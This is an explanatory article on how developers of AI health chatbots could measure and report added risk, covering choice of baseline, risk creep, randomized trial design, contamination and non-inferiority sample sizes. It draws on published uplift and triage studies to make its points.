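| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Other public research or existing tools, "such as internet search" |
| Google DeepMind | For security levels, other public models with weaker security |

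Meta's wording is the most permissive if taken literally. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not occur without it. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would meet this test. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Amazon's wording doesn't specify whether another company's chatbot counts as an existing tool. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September 2025.

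### European and Californian law

Measure 4.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign the code to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Such a threshold could apply to absolute or marginal risk. Williams and colleagues conclude that the code appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how to secure a model against theft. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safeguards on how a model behaves.

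California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a pre-AI baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore rely on the exclusion by pointing to a web page, but not to a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion has no cut-off date, so it covers more information as more is published on the web.

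### How small increases add up

Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot allows each update to cause at most 1 more harmful outcome per 1,000 consultations than the version before it, and every update causes exactly 1 more.

| Version | Harm per 1,000 | Compared with predecessor | Compared with pre-AI mix (14.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | | −2.2 |
| First update | 13 | +1 | −1.2 |
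| Third update | 15 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Eighth update | 20 | +1 | +5.8 |

All eight updates pass, and together they add 8. From the third update on, the product is worse than what people used before AI, and by the eighth it is as harmful as having no help. Chen and Alaga warn of this pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe but the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the six companies above, calls it "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) see the danger in most companies' policies, because they compare new models with earlier AI rather than with people working without AI.

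A limit on each release also gives developers a reason to split updates. An update that added 2 per 1,000 would exceed the limit, but the developer could release half of it in March and the other half in April. A limit on the total increase per year, or since a fixed date, closes this loophole.

The increase can be unintentional. If the developer's trials cannot detect differences smaller than 1 per 1,000, harm can rise by almost that much at each update without anyone noticing. Users' growing trust in the AI could cause such a rise even while its answers improve.

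Advice may also improve from one model to the next, in which case the previous model becomes the stricter baseline. Suppose the chatbot's rate of harmful outcomes falls from 12 per 1,000 to 6 over several updates, then rises to 10. The latest version still passes the pre-AI test easily, with 4.2 fewer harmful outcomes per 1,000 than the pre-AI mix. But people who were using the previous version now suffer 4 more per 1,000. Writers on weapons risk have had less reason to worry about this, because more capable models are usually more dangerous in that field. For health advice, a developer that looks only at the pre-AI baseline could miss a serious decline.

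### When a competitor sets the standard

Developers defend the competitor baseline by arguing that safeguards achieve little when an equally capable model lacks them, since a terrorist refused by one chatbot can turn to another. Safeguards also take time and money, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that a baseline fixed at a past date could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less strict. The Forum adds that such a baseline ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI.

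Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same, so comparison with competitors can raise standards as well as lower them.

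Williams and colleagues object that the competitor baseline lets the least responsible developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose five health chatbots have harm rates of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 16 per 1,000 consultations. If each handles 1,000 consultations, they lead to 52 harmful outcomes in total. If the four better ones relax their safeguards until they match the worst, the total rises to 80, yet each developer can truthfully say that its product is no more harmful than one already on the market. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would limit this increase but not prevent it. If all four stopped at a rate of 15, the total would be 76. But the condition would keep any of the four from setting a new, lower standard for the rest.

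The developers' defence is also weaker for advice, because the safeguards of the chatbot with a rate of 8 protect its users whatever its competitors do, and those users are not looking for a careless chatbot.

Still, strict safeguards could drive users away. If the best chatbot sent so many people to a doctor that 30% of its users left for the worst one, the average harm among its original users would be

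0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 16 = 10.4

per 1,000. A slightly more relaxed version with a rate of 10 that kept all of them would do less harm. A developer who wants to use this argument needs evidence that users really leave, where they go, and that the relaxed version would keep them. The fact that a worse chatbot exists is not enough.

It is also hard to establish how dangerous a competitor's model is. Williams and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that has this much difficulty assessing its own model will have more with a competitor's, and it has a financial reason to conclude that the competitor's is more dangerous. Comparing models is somewhat easier for health advice, because anyone can put the same thousand questions to two chatbots, though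 this compares only their answers.

Koessler and colleagues also point out that if baselines include systems that competitors have not yet released, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Why marginal risk can be smallest when danger is greatest

For catastrophes that could happen only once, the competitor baseline has a stranger defect. Suppose each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing the same catastrophe. The total probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last developer adds only the chance that it causes the catastrophe and none of the others do, which is

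p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With five developers and a p of 1%, the total is 4.9% and the last developer adds 0.96 percentage points, or about a fifth. With a p of 50%, the total is 96.9% and the last developer adds only 3.1 points, or about a thirtieth, because the others would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. The same calculation applies to each of the five. Their separate marginal risks add up to 15.6 points, but if all five stopped together, the risk would fall by 96.9 points.

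The formula assumes independence, but developers use similar technology, so their models may fail for the same reasons, which would make each one's marginal risk even smaller. The formula also leaves out competition, which could increase marginal risk because an additional developer may push the others to take more risks.

Harm from advice mostly doesn't have this structure. If one chatbot keeps a person with a heart attack at home, a rival chatbot might still harm somebody else just as much. Developers of health chatbots therefore have less excuse to treat their contribution as negligible. Williams and colleagues note that even when several companies contribute to a single injury, some courts hold each of them liable, as they have in asbestos cases.

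### Reporting both baselines

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers compare a model with other models, but not only with them. A developer who combined these recommendations would report marginal risk against both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. This is well worth doing for advice, because each figure shows a problem that the other can miss. The pre-AI figure would have shown the creep from 12 to 20, and the comparison with the previous model would have shown the decline from 6 to 10.

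The two figures are connected:

R(new) − R(pre-AI) = [R(new) − R(previous)] + [R(previous) − R(pre-AI)].

A developer could therefore measure the pre-AI difference once and add the change from each update to a running total, but the errors would also accumulate. If each comparison has a margin of error of ±1 per 1,000 and the errors are independent, the sum of eight changes has a margin of about ±2.8 per 1,000. The developer would have to measure the pre-AI difference again from time to time.

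Measuring what people would do without AI becomes harder every year. Researchers can ask a control group to avoid chatbots and turn off a search engine's AI answers, but they cannot restore the habits people had in 2021. Someone who has asked AI about every symptom for three years may have become worse at searching, which would make the pre-AI alternative look more dangerous than it was. Old records from nurse lines and hospitals avoid this problem, but they reflect the illnesses and health services of their time. It seems best to exclude the AI systems and keep everything else current, so that a new drug or the closure of a nurse line is not counted as an effect of the chatbot.

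Reporting two figures also gives a developer two chances to find a favorable one, so the developer should set a limit for each before testing and treat a failure on either as a failure overall. The Frontier Model Forum suggests another approach: developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. This would force laggards to improve if the baseline meant typical practice, but it would not constrain anyone if it meant the weakest practice.

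Neither figure limits absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI developers' shifting baselines with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit does not change when another manufacturer's aircraft crash more often. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on the overall level of risk from its models. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports are supposed to be candid even when a model poses absolute risk but adds little to the risk from competitors' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also expresses concern that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken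 their own.

The hypothetical chatbot improves on the pre-AI mix, but at 50 million consultations a month, its users would still have 600,000 harmful outcomes.

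## Running the comparison and showing that the difference is small

The example assumed harm rates for the invented chatbot and its alternatives. A real developer would have to measure them, preferably in a randomized trial, and then show that the chatbot adds little or no harm. Showing this requires far more participants than most studies of AI have had.

### Fixing the question

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, includes a template sentence that any clear result should fit. For chest pain, it might read: "Over 24 hours, access to version X of the chatbot changed the share of adults with new chest pain who wrongly stayed at home by Y percentage points (confidence interval Z), compared with access to a search engine." The developer should settle every part except Y and Z before the trial starts.

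| Choice | In the chest-pain trial | Danger of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have just developed chest pain | Healthy volunteers who imagine symptoms may decide differently |
| Decision | Go to hospital or wait | "See a doctor next week" could count as either |
| AI version | One model with its instructions, filters and search tools | An update could change the advice halfway through |
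| Comparator | A search engine without AI answers | People in both arms could be reading AI advice |
| Outcome | Waiting when hospital care was needed | Researchers could later pick the measure that looks best |
| Time horizon | 24 hours | People who wait overnight and then go could count either way |

Researchers' budgets often determine whom they recruit. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Another complained that people don't distinguish between how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after a few years of practice. A trial measures current performance, but a developer deciding whether to launch a product often needs to know about performance after that practice.

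### Building the control arm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose design is a good model, although it concerns misuse and not advice. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five harmless biology tasks that resemble work someone could misuse. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

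People in the AI arm could still use the ordinary internet, so the trial measured the effect of adding AI to it. A trial that gave one group only a chatbot and the other only a search engine would measure the effect of replacing search. A developer who claims that a chatbot merely replaces search needs the second design, but the first is more realistic for the many people who use both.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones to keep AI out of the control arm, and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, along with the AI answers in search engines. Participants could read online forums but not post in them, and had no email or messaging, so they couldn't ask anyone for help. The two arms worked in separate rooms. When the trial ended, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm said they had occasionally used AI anyway, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

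Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, including those who would then have no access to it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain why this is sensible in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. If only the AI group were trained, it might also learn about the subject, and the researchers would mistake the effect of the training for an effect of the AI.

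Researchers can hardly keep the control group from using AI in a trial of health advice, where people are at home with their own phones. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, in which the control group usually can't get the drug. Researchers can monitor AI use with participants' consent, or let participants admit at the end that they used AI without losing their pay. Bonuses for good performance make people try harder, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

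### How contamination can hide harm

Suppose that a chatbot really adds 3 harmful outcomes per 1,000 relative to search, and that a developer has promised to add no more than 2. In the trial, 90% of the AI arm use the chatbot and the rest search instead. But 30% of the control arm secretly use it too. The arms then differ in chatbot use by only 60 percentage points, and if the chatbot affects everyone equally, the expected difference in harm is

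0.6 × 3 = 1.8

per 1,000. The chatbot appears to meet a limit that it actually exceeds.

AI use in the control arm contaminates the trial and makes the chatbot's effect look smaller. A developer therefore has an incentive to prevent contamination when trying to show that the chatbot helps, but to allow it when trying to show that the chatbot does little harm. It would be wise to agree before the trial on how much contamination would make the result unusable.

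Reading a search engine's AI answers counts as contamination only if the baseline excludes them.

### Changing models, uneven skill and expectations

An AI product can change during a trial without notice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the two arms remain comparable, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, they don't all receive the same treatment. The interviewees proposed that AI companies guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

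Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out. ChatGPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. Allowing new models was reasonable for learning what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025, but a safety case for one version of a chatbot needs a trial of that version.

Users also differ in skill. In the AI arm, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Heavier users did no better on the one task for which the researchers analysed this. Researchers can measure AI skill beforehand and spread skilled users evenly between the arms. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether the effect differs between skilled and unskilled users takes about four times as many participants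 as detecting the main effect.

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may affect the result. In the biology trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it less helpful. Hong and colleagues could still conceal each participant's arm from the analysts and the staff who judged the results.

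Participants' expectations of the AI can distort a study that tries to isolate a model's ability. In a study of downstream decisions, however, researchers should want to include trust in the AI, because it is part of how advice causes harm. The main concern is that people might trust a chatbot more when researchers give it to them than when they find it themselves.

### Analysing people by the arm they were assigned to

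The standard analysis compares everyone assigned to the AI with everyone assigned to the comparator, regardless of what they did afterward. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start. Dropping people who quit or broke the rules can undo this, because those who remain in one group may differ from those who remain in the other.

In the biology trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. On one task, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). A researcher who saw both results before choosing an analysis could report whichever suited them, but Hong and colleagues had registered their choice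 before they learned who was in which arm.

Missing participants matter even more in a trial of harm, because someone who stops answering messages may be in intensive care. Counting them all as unharmed could miss the outcomes the trial is meant to find. Hospital and death records would help trace them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a higher dropout rate in one arm as a possible sign of harm.

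Analysis by assignment includes the contamination described above, which is a weakness in this setting. In the example, it gives 1.8 per 1,000 instead of the true 3. Dividing 1.8 by the 60-percentage-point difference in chatbot use (0.6) recovers the 3, provided that assignment affects people only through their use of the chatbot. The guidelines recommend this kind of calculation as a check. A developer claiming low added risk should have to meet the standard on both figures.

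### Why two studies of novices had opposite headlines

The main outcome in the biology trial was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the headline finding was that AI had not significantly helped.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, which slightly overstates the gain because 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and 17% is about three and a half times 5%.

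The computer-based study was less strictly controlled. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. People in the control condition avoided Google's AI answers by switching to a tab that shows only web links, but the researchers could not rule out that some used AI elsewhere. Such use would have made the measured effect smaller, so it can't explain a large effect.

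The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A novice at a computer can often copy a model's answer, and the models working alone frequently beat the novices using them. In a laboratory, people also have to carry out the instructions themselves and notice when something goes wrong. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

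Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit from AI on one of their eight sets of problems, where people scored 53% with AI and 58% without. They had given both groups the scientific paper the task was based on. They suspect that AI mainly helps novices find such information, so giving it to everyone removed the advantage. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable.

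The studies' different outcome measures widened the gap. The computer-based study gave credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory study's main outcome counted someone who completed two of the three core tasks the same as someone who completed none. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. That suggests a modest benefit that the main outcome did not capture.

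Similarly, studies of advice can get different results depending on which outcome they measure. A chatbot might greatly improve people's answers to a quiz about chest pain but have little effect on a downstream decision, such as whether they go to hospital when they have chest pain at night.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A result is not statistically significant when chance alone could plausibly have produced it. That can happen because there is no real difference or because the study was too small to find one. The interval in the biology trial is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

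Hong and colleagues planned the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that, because so few people finished in either arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. They say the low numbers limit what anyone can learn from the main result.

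A rule that treats a non-significant difference as evidence of safety rewards developers for running small studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with five people in each arm. Three of the five with AI finished the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers call the study too small for statistical conclusions, but a careless developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though three times as many people finished on their first attempt with AI as without it.

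Larger studies can have the same problem when they put the burden of proof on showing risk. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether a model helped 527 non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale experts used to rate the plans, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise earlier work. These conditions are sensible for concluding that a model is dangerous, but a study may fail to meet them only because it is imprecise.

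The 10% threshold is still useful, because Gupta and colleagues set it in advance. To support a claim of safety, they could require the whole interval for the improvement to lie below 10%, so that an imprecise study would fail.

### Non-inferiority

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an old one. Before the trial, they choose a non-inferiority margin, which for AI advice would be the largest increase in harm that still counts as little added risk. The AI passes if the upper confidence limit for the increase is below this margin. The researchers assume the AI is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise.

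Suppose a developer compares a chatbot with a search engine and allows a margin M of 2 extra harmful outcomes per 1,000 people. Let p_AI and p_b be the true rates of harm in the two arms. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_AI(1 − p_AI) + p_b(1 − p_b)] / (M − (p_AI − p_b))².

The two z values come from the normal distribution and set the risks of error. With a one-sided error of 5%, z_α is 1.645, and a chatbot that adds exactly 2 per 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. With 80% power, z_β is 0.842, and a chatbot that meets the developer's assumptions has an 80% chance of passing. If the true rate is 14 per 1,000 in both arms, then

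n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (2 × 0.014 × 0.986) / 0.002² ≈ 43,000.

The trial needs about 86,000 people in total. Even at that size, the one-sided uncertainty is about 1.3 per 1,000, so the chatbot would fail if its observed rate exceeded the search engine's by more than about 0.7 per 1,000.

With 600 people per arm, the uncertainty is

1.645 × √(2 × 0.014 × 0.986 / 600) ≈ 0.011,

or 11 per 1,000. The researchers would expect only about eight harmful outcomes in each arm. If they observed exactly the same number in both, the chatbot's true rate could still be 25 per 1,000 where the search engine's is 14. In the invented example, people with no help at all had a rate of 20.

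The required number depends heavily on the margin and on how good the chatbot really is:

| True rate with search | True rate with chatbot | Margin | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 per 1,000 | 14 per 1,000 | 4 per 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 14 per 1,000 | 14 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 43,000 |
| 14 per 1,000 | 14 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 171,000 |
| 14 per 1,000 | 12 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 10,000 |
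| 14 per 1,000 | 15 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 177,000 |

To show that its chatbot isn't much worse than search, a developer needs about 10,000 people per arm if the chatbot is actually safer, and almost 18 times as many if it is slightly worse but within the margin.

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. AI companies can recruit on a larger scale, since some chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. One interviewee pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway. If a company chose at random who got access first, it could compare those users with the ones still waiting. It would still need to find out what happened to people in both groups, which is probably the most expensive part.

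### Choosing the margin

A wide margin makes a trial cheaper to run, so the developer should base the margin on how much harm is tolerable and write down the reasons before seeing any results. At 50 million consultations a month, 2 extra harmful outcomes per 1,000 consultations would mean 100,000 more harmful outcomes each month. Many people would not call that little added risk, and a regulator could reasonably demand a smaller margin.

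The margin should also be well below the comparator's benefit. In the invented example, search prevents 6 harmful outcomes per 1,000 relative to no help. With a margin above 6, a chatbot that was no better than no help could pass as an acceptable replacement for search.

### Showing that the trial could have detected harm

A sloppy trial is less likely to find a difference between its arms, which can make non-inferiority easier to show. If participants skim the advice and do what they would have done anyway, the two arms will look alike however bad the chatbot is. The same happens if the researchers ask only easy questions or record outcomes carelessly. A narrow confidence interval around zero does not rule out these problems, because it shows only that the arms were similar under the trial's conditions.

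Researchers can add a third arm with no assistance to check whether their trial can detect a difference they have good reason to expect. If search users avoid more harm than people with no help, searching affected their decisions and the trial detected the effect. If those two arms look the same, finding little difference between the chatbot and search is much less reassuring.

Researchers can also include cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong, as Spatharioti and colleagues did with their fifth pair of cars. Deliberately giving bad advice to someone with real chest pain would be unethical, but researchers could use written cases and explain the errors afterwards.

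Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a good test of misuse is one that few people can complete unaided, because if most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to improve on them. In a trial of advice, by contrast, people using the comparator must get most cases right, or the chatbot will have little room to make decisions worse.

The direction of the statistical test also matters. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test for whether AI raised the completion rate, which suited a study of misuse. If the developer of a health chatbot copied this method and tested only for better decisions, the test could not detect harm, however large.

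Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that laboratory uplift studies should give up on statistical power and aim for detailed descriptions of how people use AI, because the people and conditions vary too much. Close observation is a good way to discover how advice goes wrong, but it can't establish that harm rises by less than 2 in 1,000. A developer who makes that kind of claim needs a large sample.

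### Rare and severe outcomes

Even a trial with 43,000 people per arm would reveal little about deaths. If nobody in the chatbot arm died, the true death rate could still be as high as about 7 per 100,000, since the upper 95% limit after zero events in n people is roughly 3/n. At 50 million consultations a month, that rate would mean 3,500 deaths a month.

Researchers therefore measure a more common step toward the severe outcome. For advice, a natural choice is the decision a person makes after receiving it. Suppose 32% of people whose chest pain needs hospital care stay at home after using a search engine, and the developer sets a margin of 3 percentage points. If the chatbot is no worse, the same formula gives about 3,000 people per arm.

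The developer must then translate the margin into harm. If one in twenty of those who wrongly stay at home suffers lasting damage, a margin of 3 percentage points corresponds to 1.5 extra cases of lasting damage per 1,000 people. This calculation assumes that the one-in-twenty rate applies to both arms. It would fail if the chatbot mostly reassured people with severe heart attacks while the search engine mostly reassured those with milder ones. The developer could check by having doctors rate how serious each case was without knowing which source the person had used.

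Intermediate measures can also miss harm that arises in other ways. A chatbot might lead just as many people to seek hospital care as a search engine does, but advise some of them to take a dangerous drug first. The researchers should record serious harm of any kind, even if there are too few cases for a statistical test.

### Reporting the trial

STREAM's 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, in which models answer questions without human participants. In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally recommend that researchers running uplift studies report how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, which models and safeguards were active, how they tried to prevent contamination, and what the study had the statistical power to detect. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies' reports often don't even make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

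Two of the criteria for benchmarks would apply equally well to a trial of AI advice. A company should state in advance which results would rule a danger in or out, and it should describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state in the abstract whether they were testing for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. This makes it harder to present a trial that failed to find a benefit as proof of safety. The guidelines also recommend reporting all important harms in each arm, even if they are not statistically significant, and disclosing any support from the company whose product is being tested.

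Researchers should also report changes of plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial had ended, but before they knew who had used AI. They disclosed the change and explained that the original standard was unrealistic with the materials supplied.

Researchers also have to specify what a trial covers. One researcher warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift along one route to misuse does not rule out uplift along others. Likewise, a developer who shows that a chatbot is safe enough for questions about chest pain has not shown that it is safe for questions about mixing medicines.

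## Decision support: AI advice compared with what people would otherwise use

A claim that AI advice adds little risk compares a person using an AI with the same person using their ordinary sources, a baseline researchers often call "the person alone". Most published tests of health chatbots instead measure the AI alone, because typing in a written case and grading the reply is much cheaper than testing people.

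Testing the AI alone leaves out how people describe their symptoms and what they do with the advice. A written case includes every important symptom, but a woman with a tight chest might not mention that her arm aches. Grading the reply as if it were the decision also assumes that everyone follows the advice exactly. People can therefore do much worse with an AI than the AI does by itself, or better if they notice its mistakes.

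### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people alone, people with AI, and the AI alone. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

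The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Letting people choose has an advantage over assigning them all to a search engine, because the group's average then reflects the mix of sources they chose, and nobody has to estimate each source's share. But these people were responding to hypothetical symptoms in an online study, and presumably few of them phoned a nurse.

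| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person using the model named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person using the model chose the right level | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

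On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in under 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). With that ratio, if the rate among AI users was 34%, the control group's rate was about 48%.

The groups did not differ detectably in the level of care they chose, which is the downstream decision. About 43% of all answers were right, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. With 600 answers per group, a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. Any of the models could have led to somewhat worse choices than the control group's without a detectable difference, so a developer could not use this result to meet a margin of 3 percentage points.

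The table shows that accuracy fell at two points. Models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full case, and people then failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, so users had to choose among them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important information, and the person supplied more later in only 7 of those. Two people described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

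Tests without human participants would not have predicted these failures. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing a level of care, and did not predict which ones they would find hard when naming conditions.

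All three models were available in 2024, when the researchers collected the data, and current models are far stronger. A stronger model would probably suggest fewer irrelevant conditions, which would make choosing among them easier. It might not help someone who leaves out the important symptom, unless it asks about it.

### When users enter the whole case

A trial with one of the same models had the opposite result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 German medical students diagnosed three written cases. Half could use GPT-4o as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources, mostly Google. Students with GPT-4o made the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group and 71.6% for GPT-4o alone.

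The students knew some medicine, and the researchers made sure GPT-4o got all the information by having anyone who entered an incomplete case do it again. Students in the AI group also attempted each case without GPT-4o first, which gave them longer to think. A developer could cite this trial for a product that collects a full history before it answers, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot that answers whatever the user types.

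Even here, GPT-4o's advice made students less accurate on one case. The patient was a 20-year-old with rheumatoid arthritis, but GPT-4o usually diagnosed a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. Only one of the 34 students in the AI group had chosen that diagnosis beforehand, but 13 chose it afterwards. The share with the right answer fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit for the childhood disease and kept their correct original answers.

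### Tests with no comparison group

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. It chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, and too high a level in 83 of 128 responses to cases suitable for home care.

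The 52% figure for emergencies comes from only two clinical situations. ChatGPT Health underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and a dangerous complication of diabetes in 5 of 32. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such error in 128 responses. The overall rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included.

These absolute error rates cannot show whether ChatGPT Health adds risk. If 70% of people with emergencies like those in the test would have waited at home after using their usual sources, a chatbot that told 52% of them to wait could reduce delays. If only 20% would have waited, the same chatbot could cause many delays.

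The test required a single choice, whereas an ordinary reply might have explained when to wait and when to seek care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises this objection in response. That study had no human participants either, so it concerns how to measure the AI alone.

Newer models do better on some written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. But newer models still often fail to ask for missing information. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed the symptoms in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, the benchmark scored only 33.5%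 of replies as doing so, even when the models were told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. That suggests the incomplete first messages in the British trial would still cause problems.

### Trials of newer systems

Most trials that let people use newer systems have addressed other questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered through Google's health app to 5,960 US adults. It compared two chatbots designed to prepare people for a doctor's visit with a third, more basic chatbot. People felt better prepared with the specialized versions, but because every group used a chatbot, the study cannot show how the chatbots compare with search or no help. Maier and colleagues included a group without AI in their trial of ChatGPT-5.5, but the decision was about a donation.

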